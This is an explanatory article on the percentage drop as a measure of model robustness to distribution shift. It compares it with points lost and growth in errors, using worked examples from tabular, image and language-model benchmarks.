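# Percentage drop as a measure of robustness to distribution shift: how to compute it, where it misleads, and what to report with it

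## What the percentage drop is and why it is reported

The percentage drop measures a machine learning model's robustness as the share of its score that it loses when the data it works on differ from the data it learned from. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly under normal conditions and 60% under changed ones has a percentage drop of 25%. Researchers report the figure, under half a dozen names, for language models, object detectors, sensor systems and models that read tables of records.

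A model learns from training data, which are examples labelled with the right answer. Its developers then score it on test data, more such examples that it has not seen. If both sets come from the same source, the test score is a reasonable forecast of how the model will do in use. The forecast can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) traces such shifts to changes in the population and to faults in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs. For example, a lender's model may be used on a new kind of borrower, or on the same borrowers with the income field filled in wrongly.

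*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that work on tables, uses the example of a system that monitors a forest for disease, with each sensor supplying one column of the table. If a sensor wears out and is replaced by one with a different precision, the table keeps the same columns, but the distribution of readings in one of them changes. If the sensor fails and is not replaced, the result is a feature shift, which means that some input columns are missing (or new) at test time. Most models cannot run with a column missing, so something has to fill the gap, typically the column's average from the training data. *TabFSBench* reserves "distribution shift" for the first case, though in the wider sense of the term a feature shift is one kind of distribution shift.

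### The scores that can drop

Accuracy is the share of right answers. If the forest system classifies 80 plots out of 100 correctly, its accuracy is 80% and its error rate, the share of wrong answers, is 20%.

ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks cases in a yes-or-no task. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased plot a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It does not depend on the cut-off for raising an alarm.

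When a model predicts a number, such as the count of diseased trees in a plot, the usual score is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. An RMSE of 5 means the predictions are typically off by about five trees. A lower RMSE is better, which causes a problem discussed later.

A report of a percentage drop needs to name the score, because the choice of score can determine whether there is a drop at all. *End-to-End Compression for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives results for TabPFNv2, a neural network for tables, on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit. Under shift, the model's accuracy fell from 0.745 to 0.440, a percentage drop of 41%, while its ROC-AUC rose slightly, from 0.714 to 0.724. This is probably because the model still ranked borrowers about as well as before but its cut-off no longer suited the new ones. *What Does 99% Accuracy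 Measure?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a fake-news detector on unfamiliar topics, where ROC-AUC stayed high but the yes-or-no decisions became unusable without recalibration.

### From points lost to the percentage drop

The calculation needs two numbers. The clean score is the model's score on test data without the shift, and the shifted score is its score on test data with it. Subtracting gives the points lost. Dividing the points lost by the clean score gives the percentage drop:

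percentage drop = (clean score − shifted score) / clean score × 100

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, it loses 80 − 60 = 20 points, and the percentage drop is 20 / 80 × 100 = 25%. A drop of 0% means no loss, and a drop of 100% means the score on the shifted data is zero. A negative drop means the model did better on the shifted data, which sometimes happens.

"A 20% drop" is ambiguous on its own. For a model with a clean accuracy of 80%, it could mean a loss of 20 points, which leaves 60%, or a loss of a fifth of the score, which leaves 64%. The gap between the two readings grows as the clean score falls, so a model that starts at 40% would end at either 20% or 32%.

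Current papers do not agree on whether to divide the drop by the clean score. *TESTNAV* (2026), which searches for combinations of disturbances that break a model, defines "performance degradation" as the clean score minus the perturbed score, with improvements counted as zero and no division. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) also uses the plain difference under that name. *RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026), which tests image models on degraded satellite products, divides by the clean score. It reports that chains of defects increase the drop by as much as 38 percentage points beyond that of the worst single defect. Because these are points of percentage drop, 38 of them would equal 19 points of score for a model with a clean score of 50. Elsewhere, Faruk and colleagues write that a loss of image resolution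 lowers the score by "about 20% of the clean score", wording that is worth copying because it has only one reading.

### One quantity, several names and signs

The formula rearranges to 1 − (shifted score / clean score), which is best known as the Performance Drop Rate, or PDR. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name in a study of language models whose instructions contained typos, swapped synonyms or irrelevant sentences. *J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adopted it as the "Performance Drop Ratio" for a test that inserted misleading legal material into criminal cases. The same formula appears as "Relative Adversarial Accuracy Drop" in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (Guerranti, Yi and colleagues, 2023) and as rPD in *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of systems that look for missing people in aerial photographs.

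Other researchers report the percentage of the clean score that remains rather than the percentage lost. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, averaged each detector's score over 15 kinds of image corruption at five severities, divided the average by the clean score, and called the result relative performance under corruption, or rPC. One detector, Faster R-CNN, scored 80.5 on clean images from PASCAL VOC and 48.6 on corrupted ones. Its rPC is 60.4%, so its percentage drop is 39.6%. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) applies the same ratio to accuracy and calls it "retention".

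Cheng and colleagues subtract in the other order, defining the gap as (metric_i − metric_0) / metric_0, where metric_0 is the clean score and metric_i is the score with i columns missing. Worse performance therefore gives a negative gap for accuracy but a positive one for RMSE, which rises as predictions get worse. With 20% of the columns missing, CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, has an average gap of −0.035 on the yes-or-no tasks, a 3.5% loss of accuracy, and +0.250 on the tasks with numerical answers, a 25% increase in error.

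The direction of rPC flips in the same way. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) adapts rPC to models that estimate one physical quantity from other sensors' readings, and scores those models by RMSE. Its rPC is 1 when performance does not drop and rises above 1 as errors grow, whereas the original rPC falls as performance worsens.

| Measure | Where | Example | Value | Harm appears as |
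|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop, rPD | Faruk and colleagues; *AegisBench* | accuracy 80% to 60% | 25% | a positive number |
| PDR | Zhu and colleagues; Hu and colleagues | accuracy 80% to 60% | 0.25 | a positive number |
| Relative Adversarial Accuracy Drop | Guerranti and colleagues | accuracy 80% to 60% | 0.25 | a positive number |
| Performance gap | Cheng and colleagues | accuracy 80% to 60% | −0.25 | a negative number |
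| Performance gap | Cheng and colleagues | RMSE 10 to 12 | +0.20 | a positive number |
| rPC | Michaelis and colleagues | score 80 to 60 | 75% | a value below 100% |
| rPC | Brandt and colleagues | RMSE 10 to 12 | 1.20 | a value above 1 |

Signs are easy to get wrong, even in published papers. Guerranti and colleagues state that a lower drop means a more robust model. They then subtract a reference model's drop from that of the model under study and write that a positive result means the model under study does better, although by their own definition it means that model is less robust.

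*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies PDR to ROUGE-L, a score for the overlap between a machine's summary and a reference summary. For its own method on one news dataset, the paper lists drops of 0.0006, 0.0015 and 0.0057, without signs, and an average of 0.0012. The plain average of those three numbers is 0.0026. The average would be 0.0012 if the two smaller entries were gains that cancelled part of the loss. The paper uses the 0.0012 average to report an 81% reduction in PDR against a rival method. With the unsigned average of 0.0026, the reduction would be about 60%.

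Papers that use the same name for the measure may calculate it differently. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites the PDR of Zhu and colleagues but calculates the drop for each test item and then averages the drops, whereas the original adds up all the scores before dividing. Suppose two items score 1.0 and 0.5 on clean data and 0.5 each under the shift. The total falls from 1.5 to 1.0, a drop of 33%. The drops for the individual items are 50% and 0%, which average 25%.

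### The case for dividing

Zhu and colleagues argue that the absolute drop "may not provide a meaningful comparison" across their tasks, because the tasks used different metrics and the models started from different levels on each. They scored classification by accuracy, reading comprehension by F1 (which balances missed answers against false ones) and translation by BLEU (which counts phrases shared with a reference translation). If a BLEU score falls from 30 to 24 and an accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the losses are 6 and 18 points, but both are drops of 20%.

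Later users give similar reasons. *AegisBench* divides by each model's clean score because its datasets "do not share a difficulty floor". Faruk and colleagues compare each model with its own baseline because the models read different spectral bands and have different output layers, so ranking them by clean score would be unfair. Brandt and colleagues want to measure degradation "independently of where a model starts". Guerranti and colleagues make the strongest claim, that division ensures a fair comparison even between models with different clean accuracies.

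Some of these reasons are better than others. Dividing each error by its own clean value cancels the units, which is a real advantage for RMSE because errors in heartbeats per minute and in micrograms of dust per cubic metre otherwise have no common scale. It is less clear that losing a fifth of a BLEU score is as bad as losing a fifth of accuracy, but the two drops can at least be reported in the same column.

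Dividing by the clean score corrects for models' different starting points only if a shift takes the same fraction of every model's score, and sometimes it takes roughly the same number of points instead. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a stronger image-processing network, its clean score on the COCO image collection rose from 36.3 to 41.3, but the points lost to corruption hardly changed, from 18.1 to 17.9. The percentage drop still fell from 50% to 43%, mostly because the clean score in the denominator had grown.

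The percentage drop shows which model loses least when the data change, not which model works best on the changed data. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by their score on corrupted images and report rPC as a supplement. Brandt and colleagues warn that a model can be accurate but fragile, or robust but not very good.

Cheng and colleagues found that the model with the smallest percentage drop can be one of the least accurate. On the yes-or-no tasks with 20% of the columns missing, NODE, a neural network modelled on ensembles of decision trees, had the smallest drop of 24 models, losing 0.9% of its accuracy. But it ranked 23rd for accuracy under that shift, and had ranked 22nd on clean data. CatBoost lost 3.5%, nearly four times as much, but still ranked first under the shift, so it would be the better choice for a forester whose sensor has failed.

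## Fixing the two scores before dividing them

Testing a model on missing columns means deciding which columns to remove and what input the model gets in their place. The shifted score depends on both decisions, which can change the percentage drop more than the choice of model does. *TabFSBench* is a useful running example because it reports results under several of these choices.

### Choosing the columns to remove

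The benchmark has 12 datasets: four with yes-or-no answers, four with more than two classes, and four with numerical answers. The smallest has four measurements for each of 150 irises, and the largest has about 84,000 rows and 54 columns. Every model trains on all the columns, and some columns are removed only at test time.

Cheng and colleagues remove one column at a time in some tests. In others, they rank the columns by how strongly each correlates with the answer, then remove more and more of them, starting from either the most or the least relevant. They also remove columns at random and average the scores over up to 10,000 combinations for each number of columns removed. A heart-disease dataset with 11 columns has only 55 possible pairs to remove, so the average can cover them all, but a physics dataset with 50 columns has about ten billion possible sets of ten, so the average comes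 from a sample.

The choice of which columns to remove greatly affects the drop. On the heart data, CatBoost has a clean accuracy of 87.9%. Removing two random columns reduces it to 82.6% on average, a drop of 6.0%. Removing only the column most strongly correlated with the diagnosis reduces it to 66.3%, a drop of 24.6%, while removing any other single column causes a drop of at most 4.0%. A full description of the shift therefore includes how the missing columns were chosen, as well as how many there were.

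Averaging over random column removals suits a user who doesn't know which columns will fail, but a user who does know should remove those columns instead. Real columns also often fail together. Cheng and colleagues have started on a version of the heart data where patients who had no electrocardiogram lack both columns that come from it, and patients who skipped the exercise test lack two others.

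### Filling the gap

Cheng and colleagues fill a missing numerical column with its average in the training data, and a missing categorical column with its most common value in that data. For comparison, they also try random values and each model's own way of handling missing values. CatBoost treats a missing value as if it were the column's minimum. Most of the neural networks have no such mechanism, so they receive zeros.

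The table compares CatBoost with a plain neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) on the heart data, with two of the 11 columns missing. The clean scores are 87.9% for CatBoost and 84.8% for the MLP.

| Filling rule | CatBoost, shifted accuracy | CatBoost, percentage drop | MLP, shifted accuracy | MLP, percentage drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training average or commonest value | 82.6% | 6.0% | 83.3% | 1.8% |
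| The model's own rule | 82.0% | 6.7% | 70.4% | 17.0% |
| Random value | 80.7% | 8.2% | 66.5% | 21.6% |

The MLP looks much more robust than CatBoost with average filling, but much less robust with each model's own filling rule. The models and the missing columns are the same in both rows, so a percentage drop for missing columns means little unless the report states the filling rule.

Cheng and colleagues reject filling missing values with zeros because zeros would add an artificial shift. Suppose a blood-pressure column averages 130 and the monitor breaks. Filling the gap with 130 removes the information but gives the model a value common in its training data. Filling it with 0 also presents a patient unlike any in that data, which may push the prediction a long way off. The drop then reflects both the lost column and the impossible reading. (If the software has already rescaled every column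 to average zero, the two rules coincide, so it helps to say whether the filling happens before or after rescaling.) Zeros are still the right test for a system that records a zero when a sensor fails, because the same shift will then occur in use.

In some datasets, zero is the usual value. In data on gut microbes, for example, each column gives one species' share of a sample, and most entries are zero. Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, altered only the columns that a preliminary analysis had marked as uninformative, so that a drop would reflect unfamiliar-looking data and not lost information. Replacing zeros with realistic values from other samples did the most harm. TabDPT, a pretrained model for tables, lost up to 32 points of ROC-AUC that way. Removing whole columns was usually mild, and on one diabetes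 dataset it raised a random forest's ROC-AUC by 7.4 points on average. However, removing a common species also inflates the shares of all the others, because the shares in each row must add up to one.

Removing every column is a simple way to check a removal procedure. The model then receives the same input for every test row, so its ROC-AUC has to be 0.5. On the heart data, 22 of the 24 models in *TabFSBench* score exactly 0.5. The exceptions are two language models adapted to tables, TabLLM at 0.732 and UniPredict at 0.856. Some information about the patients must still have reached these two models, so comparing their drops with those of the other models is probably unfair.

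### How much any model would have lost

Even with a sensible filling rule, part of a drop may occur because the remaining columns hold too little information for any model to do as well as before. Only the part that comes from the model failing to use the information those columns do hold is a weakness of the model.

A reference model trained on the shifted data can separate avoidable loss from unavoidable loss. Cheng and colleagues trained models on data with the columns already missing, then scored them on held-out data with the same columns missing. They treated the result as an upper bound on what a model can achieve under the shift. These models consistently beat models trained on the full set of columns, so some of the loss was avoidable.

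Take an invented model with a clean accuracy of 90% and a shifted accuracy of 70%, and suppose that the retrained reference reaches 78%. The points lost split at the reference score:

clean − shifted = (clean − reference) + (reference − shifted)

90 − 70 = (90 − 78) + (78 − 70) = 12 + 8

So 12 of the 20 points lost were unavoidable, and the model could have kept the other 8. Dividing each part by the clean score splits the 22.2% drop into an unavoidable 13.3% and an avoidable 8.9%.

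The split can change how two models compare. If a second model falls from 90% to 77%, its percentage drop is 14.4%, so the first model looks about one and a half times as fragile. But only 1 point of the second model's loss was avoidable, compared with 8 points of the first's.

"Upper bound" is slightly too strong, because the reference measures what one kind of model can learn from one amount of data. A better model might reach 82%, in which case only 8 of the 20 points were unavoidable. When comparing models, it is best to use the highest retrained score as the reference for all of them. Otherwise, if a weak model also scores low after retraining, too much of its drop will be counted as unavoidable.

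The other limitation is that a reference can be hard to obtain. Deleting columns from the training data requires no new data, but a shift to a new hospital requires enough labelled patients from that hospital to train on. Each combination of missing columns also needs its own reference, which is impractical for 10,000 combinations.

### When the class balance changes

Overall accuracy can fall even if accuracy on each class stays the same. Suppose a forest-monitoring model classifies 95% of healthy plots correctly but only 60% of diseased ones. If 80% of the plots are healthy, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. If the disease spreads until only 40% are healthy, its accuracy is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%. The percentage drop is 15.9%, all of it due to the new mix of plots. Reporting accuracy separately for each class or reweighting the shifted results to the original mix would reveal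 this.

A change in class balance seems to be a common cause of large drops in tabular data. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks, each with a shift such as students from new schools or patients with a different type of insurance. For well-tuned tree-based models, the loss in accuracy ranged from about 1 to 34 points and had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in class balance. Clean accuracy and the change in class balance together accounted for more than 99% of the variance in shifted accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relationship between the loss and changes in the inputs or in how the inputs relate to the answer.

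But the correlation depends heavily on a few tasks. The four with the largest changes in class balance also have the largest losses. One of them uses HELOC, the home-equity data on which TabPFNv2 lost 41% of its accuracy but none of its ROC-AUC. A changed class balance could produce that pattern, because ROC-AUC does not depend on the proportions of the two classes. Methods for handling a changed class balance did not close the gaps, and they often lowered both scores.

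### When the test items or labels differ

Removing columns from a test set leaves the rows and the correct answers unchanged. Many other shifts require a new test set, whose items may be harder or less accurately labelled. The two scores can also differ by chance. With separate test sets of 500 items each and accuracy around 80% on both, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

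The best-studied case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a new test set built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models of the time scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set, and researchers then argued about how much of that drop was due to the models.

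*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy on a replicated dataset to how its photographs were selected. The dataset's builders had matched new photographs to old ones by how often people agreed that the label fitted. These measurements were noisy, so some photographs were selected by chance and were harder than they appeared. After remeasurement and correction, only about 3.6 points remained unexplained. For a model with a clean score of 75%, the correction would reduce the percentage drop from 15.6% to 4.8%.

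Labels may also account for part of the drop. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, but the test accepts only one of them, so a model that names another is marked wrong when it has not really made a mistake. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found that such photographs are more common in ImageNetV2 and attributes a substantial part of the drop to them.

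Giving both tests to people is also a direct way to check whether the new one is harder. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested five trained people on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, after trained labellers had marked all the valid classes in 40,000 images from the two sets. The five people were equally accurate on both sets, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* also found no drop for people in a smaller check on CIFAR-10, another image collection.

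Human accuracy serves the same purpose here as the retrained reference does for missing columns. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses it this way and includes only test sets whose labels people have thoroughly reviewed, on the grounds that an ideal classifier should then have no substantial gap.

The selection of photographs explains most of the models' loss, yet people lost nothing. Both findings can hold if the new photographs are less clear-cut in ways that people could handle and the models could not. Whether this counts as a harder test or a less robust model depends on whether the model is compared with other models or with people.

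### Splitting a drop into its causes

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method that divides the points lost into three parts. Their main example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It learned from people in West Virginia, and they then used it in Maryland. The method works as follows:

1. Score the model on new people from both states. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.
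2. Train a second classifier to guess which state a person comes from, using the same columns but not the employment answer. For each person, it gives a probability *p* of coming from Maryland.
3. Give each West Virginian a weight of *p* and each Marylander a weight of 1 − *p*, with an adjustment if the two samples differ in size. People who are typical of only one state now count for little. What remains is a shared population, made up of the kinds of people who live in both.
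4. Score the employment model on this shared population twice, once with the weighted West Virginians and once with the weighted Marylanders.
5. Put the four scores in order and subtract each from the one before.

| Step between scores | What changes | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to shared population (West Virginians) | More of the familiar people whom the model finds hard | 0.78 |
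| Shared population, West Virginians to Marylanders | Similar people, but different chances of having a job | 6.29 |
| Shared population (Marylanders) to Maryland | More people of kinds rare or absent in West Virginia | 1.35 |

The parts add up to 8.4 points, or a percentage drop of about 12%, and three quarters of that drop comes from the middle row. The first part has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it could easily be zero.

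The right answer was known in this case because Cai and colleagues had created the problem by withholding the education column. Marylanders tend to have more education than West Virginians, so people who looked alike in the remaining columns had different chances of being employed in the two states. When the researchers restored the column and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

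The right fix depends on what caused the drop. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost about 17 points on the general population, and nearly all of that loss came from kinds of people who were rare or absent in its training data. Restoring a column would not help this model, but training on people of all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%.

Two models can also have almost the same drop for different reasons. On satellite images from later years, a standard network lost 7.4 points, and a network trained to make its internal features look alike on old and new images lost 7.0. Almost all of the standard network's loss came from changes in how often features occurred. The second network had mostly removed that problem, but the same features were paired with different labels in the old and new images, which accounted for 5.3 points of its loss.

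The method needs labelled examples from the new setting, though fewer than retraining would. It works only for scores that average over individual examples, such as accuracy, so it can't be used with F1 or ROC-AUC. The boundary between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary, so adding them together is often safer.

Most importantly, the two populations have to overlap. If a column is missing from every test row and the same average fills every gap, the second classifier can easily separate the two datasets, and there is little or no shared population to score. The retrained reference works better for missing columns.

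## Choosing between points lost, share of accuracy lost and growth in errors

A loss of accuracy can be stated in points. Dividing the points lost by the clean accuracy gives the percentage drop, and dividing them by the clean error rate gives the growth in errors. All three measures use the same two scores, but they can rank the same models in different orders.

### One loss, three answers

*Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) argues for the percentage drop with two invented models. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and model B's from 60% to 55%. Both lose 5 points, but Samsami and colleagues want a measure that reflects their different starting accuracies. Dividing each loss by the model's clean accuracy gives a drop of 6.25% for A and 8.33% for B, so A looks more robust.

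Comparing growth in errors reverses the ranking. A's error rate rises from 20% to 25%, a 25% increase, while B's rises from 40% to 45%, a 12.5% increase, so B looks more robust. The example is a good reason to take the starting point into account, but it doesn't explain why to divide by the starting accuracy rather than the starting error rate.

Accuracy and error rate carry the same information, because they always add up to 100%. The difference comes from the denominator, which for growth in errors is the clean error rate:

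growth in errors = points lost / clean error rate × 100

For the same number of points lost, a higher clean accuracy makes the percentage drop smaller and the growth in errors larger. The table shows this for a 2-point loss at four levels of clean accuracy.

| Accuracy | Points lost | Percentage drop | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% to 96% | 2 | 2.0% | 100% |
| 80% to 78% | 2 | 2.5% | 10% |
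| 50% to 48% | 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 20% to 18% | 2 | 10% | 2.5% |

For models that start above about 95% accuracy, the percentage drop nearly equals the points lost, so dividing by the starting accuracy changes little. Growth in errors is very sensitive in this range, since a fall from 98% to 96% doubles the error rate.

The three measures sometimes agree. Suppose A still falls from 80% to 75%, and B again starts at 60%. B does better than A on all three measures if it ends above 56.25%, and worse on all three if it ends below 50%. Between those two values, which one does better depends on the measure.

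This gives a shortcut for comparing two models that both lose accuracy. If the model with the higher clean accuracy has the smaller growth in errors, it also loses fewer points and has the smaller percentage drop. If the model with the lower clean accuracy has the smaller percentage drop, it also loses fewer points and has the smaller growth in errors. In any other case, all three measures are worth calculating.

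### Three winners on one test

Samsami and colleagues' experiments produced a more striking case than their invented one. They gave eight language models multiple-choice questions, first as written and then with a false hint, such as a note that the correct answer is A when it is B. A model that follows every hint scores zero. The table shows the results for three of the models on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

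| Model | Clean accuracy | With false hint | Points lost | Percentage drop | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 51% | 30 | 37% | 158% |
| Phi-3 medium | 72% | 44% | 28 | 39% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29% | 0% | 29 | 100% | 41% |

Among the eight models, Phi comes first on points lost, Llama on percentage drop and Gemma on growth in errors. The published accuracies have only two decimal places. More precise figures could change the order on points lost and the order of Llama and Phi on percentage drop, but not Gemma's position on percentage drop or growth in errors.

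Growth in errors ranks Gemma as the most robust model, even though Gemma got every question wrong once it saw the hints. Gemma was already wrong 71% of the time without them, so its errors could grow by at most 29 / 71, or 41%. Llama was wrong only 19% of the time, so its errors could have grown by up to 81 / 19, or 426%. The percentage drop has the same maximum, 100%, for every model, which is an advantage when some models may fail completely.

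The choice of measure also affects the main finding of *Too Big to Fool*, that larger models resist false hints better than smaller ones from the same family. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the larger model in each of the four families loses fewer points and has a smaller percentage drop. By growth in errors, the larger Llama and Gemma models still do better, but the two Phi models are about level (140% for the smaller, 146% for the larger), and the larger Mistral model does worse than the smaller one (103% against 88%).

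I would not take this as a refutation.

 A false hint tests whether a model abandons answers it would otherwise have got right, and the percentage drop comes closest to measuring that.

### ImageNet-C and the robustness that barely changed

The same ambiguity affected a well-known result about image classifiers. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. They wanted to know whether newer networks were more robust to corruption than AlexNet, from 2012.

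Their main score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each kind of corruption, they add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by AlexNet's total:

corruption error = network's total error / AlexNet's total error × 100

The mCE is the average of the 15 results. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

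A network can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on everything, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added a second score, the relative mCE. It uses the rise in error above the network's own clean error rate:

relative corruption error = network's total rise in error / AlexNet's total rise in error × 100

A rise in error equals the points of accuracy lost, so the relative mCE compares the points a network loses with the points AlexNet loses. Despite its name, it does not divide the points a network loses by that network's own clean score.

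ResNet-50, a network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7, much better than AlexNet's 100. But its relative mCE was 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that from AlexNet to ResNet, corruption robustness in itself "has barely changed".

The paper reports enough data to calculate the other measures. For example, AlexNet's error rate under Gaussian noise averages 88.6%, and ResNet-50's corruption error there is 80, so ResNet-50's error rate is about 0.80 × 88.6 = 71%. Repeating this for all 15 corruptions and averaging gives the shifted accuracies below. VGG-19 was published after AlexNet and before ResNet-50.

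| Network | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE | Points lost | Percentage drop | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 21.1% | 100 | 100 | 35.4 | 63% | 81% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 29.8% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 42.6 | 59% | 154% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39.0% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 37.1 | 49% | 155% |

ResNet-50 loses about 5% more points than AlexNet, which matches its relative mCE of 105, so "barely changed" is a fair description of the points lost. The match is not exact for every network, because the relative mCE averages 15 separate ratios and a few, such as the one for JPEG compression, have small denominators. ResNet-50 is clearly more robust than AlexNet on percentage drop, since it loses about half of its accuracy and AlexNet loses nearly two thirds, but it is clearly less robust on growth in errors.

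Larger networks in the same paper also improved on relative mCE. ResNeXt-101 had a clean error rate of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. It lost roughly 28 points, a percentage drop of about 36%, and both figures are well below AlexNet's. Its errors still more than doubled under corruption. To match AlexNet's 81% growth in errors, ResNeXt-101 would have needed a corrupted error rate of 38%, but its rate was about 49%. Growth in errors is harder to keep low when a network is more accurate on clean data, so a network can do worse on it while improving on all the other measures here.

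### The living and the dead

Medical statisticians have argued about the same choice since at least 1958, when Mindel Sheps asked whether studies should count the living or the dead. Shannin and Brumback (2022), in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, give an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Among patients in their forties, 0.9% died in Italy and 7.5% in Mexico. Among those in their sixties, the figures were 10.6% and 25.3%. The risk of death was 8.3 times as high in Mexico for the younger group and 2.4 times as high for the older group, so the gap between the countries looks larger for the younger group. Comparing survival rates instead makes the gap look larger for the older group. Shannin and Brumback also proved that when the ratios of death rates and of survival rates both show a larger gap for the same group, the difference in percentage points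 must also be larger for that group. This is the general form of the shortcut above.

The measures disagree partly because of how common the outcome is. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) illustrates this with an exam that 80% of one group and 63% of another pass. If the pass mark is lowered, the pass rates might become 95% and 87%, even though nobody's ability has changed. If we treat each pair of rates as clean and shifted accuracy, the percentage drop falls from 21% to 8%, while the growth in errors rises from 85% to 160%. Making a test easier can therefore make a model look more robust on one measure and less robust on the other. The points lost also change, from 17 to 8, so reporting the difference without dividing it by clean accuracy does not solve the problem.

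Sheps proposed choosing the denominator according to what the exposure does. Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps* that a harmful exposure acts on people who would otherwise have survived, so they are the natural group to divide by. If the exposure saved nobody, the resulting ratio is the share of would-be survivors whom it killed.

The best argument for the percentage drop is probably that it measures the share of otherwise right answers that a harmful shift turns wrong. If a shift has a 10% chance of turning each right answer wrong and corrects no wrong answers, a model with 80% accuracy falls to 72% and a model with 60% accuracy falls to 54%. Both have a percentage drop of 10%, even though they lose 8 and 6 points and their errors grow by 40% and 15%.

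The percentage drop equals the share of right answers lost only if the shift corrects no wrong answers. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 forest plots correctly, and 75 after a sensor fails. The failure may have made 5 right answers wrong and corrected none, or it may have made 15 wrong and corrected 10. The percentage drop is 6.25% either way, but in the second case the model lost nearly 19% of its right answers. When the clean and shifted tests use the same items, as they do in tests with missing columns, it is easy to count the newly wrong and newly right answers separately.

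Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, describe the choice of measure in medicine as still under active discussion. They agree with Sheps that the ratio of survivors is a natural measure for harm in a model based on Russian roulette, where the exposure adds the same chance of death for everyone. But they find that the plain difference is generally easier to carry over from one population to another.

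Real shifts don't necessarily remove the same share of every model's score. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested object detectors on degraded images and reported the share of the clean score that each one kept. The paper describes this share as "independent of absolute performance" and says this allows comparisons across models and datasets. But it also reports that the share rises roughly in line with the clean score. More accurate detectors may really be better at handling noise, but dividing by the clean score has not made the share independent of it.

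One exception involves a detector called FIBER-B, which scored 49.5 on clean images and 30.8 on pixelated ones, so it kept 62% of its score. A version with further training on RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each refer to a particular object, scored only 15.5 and 10.9, but kept 70%. The extra training made it a much worse general detector but made it look more robust. Growth in errors can't be used as a check here, because these scores are mean average precision, which combines several aspects of detection, so subtracting a score from 100 does not give a share of wrong answers.

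### Matching the measure to the use

The choice is easier when the model has a particular use. Suppose models A and B each classify 10,000 forest plots a month, and a shift lowers A's accuracy from 80% to 75% and B's from 60% to 55%.

| Question | Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many extra errors will there be? | Points lost | 500 | 500 |
| How much will the work of handling errors grow? | Growth in errors | 2,000 to 2,500, or 25% | 4,000 to 4,500, or 12.5% |
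| How much useful output will disappear? | Percentage drop | 8,000 to 7,500, or 6.25% | 6,000 to 5,500, or 8.33% |
| How many errors will remain in total? | Shifted score | 2,500 | 4,500 |

Points lost suit a user who pays the same amount for each mistake, such as the cost of sending a forester to check a plot. If each visit costs $100, the shift adds $50,000 a month with either model. Points lost are also the same size whether one counts right answers or wrong ones. The same is true of differences in log-odds and Cohen's h, two measures that don't divide by the clean score.

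Growth in errors matters to a user who has built a process around the clean error rate. If A's owner employs just enough foresters to check 2,000 mistakes a month, the owner will need a quarter more of them after the shift. This measure also suits systems that must keep failures under a strict limit.

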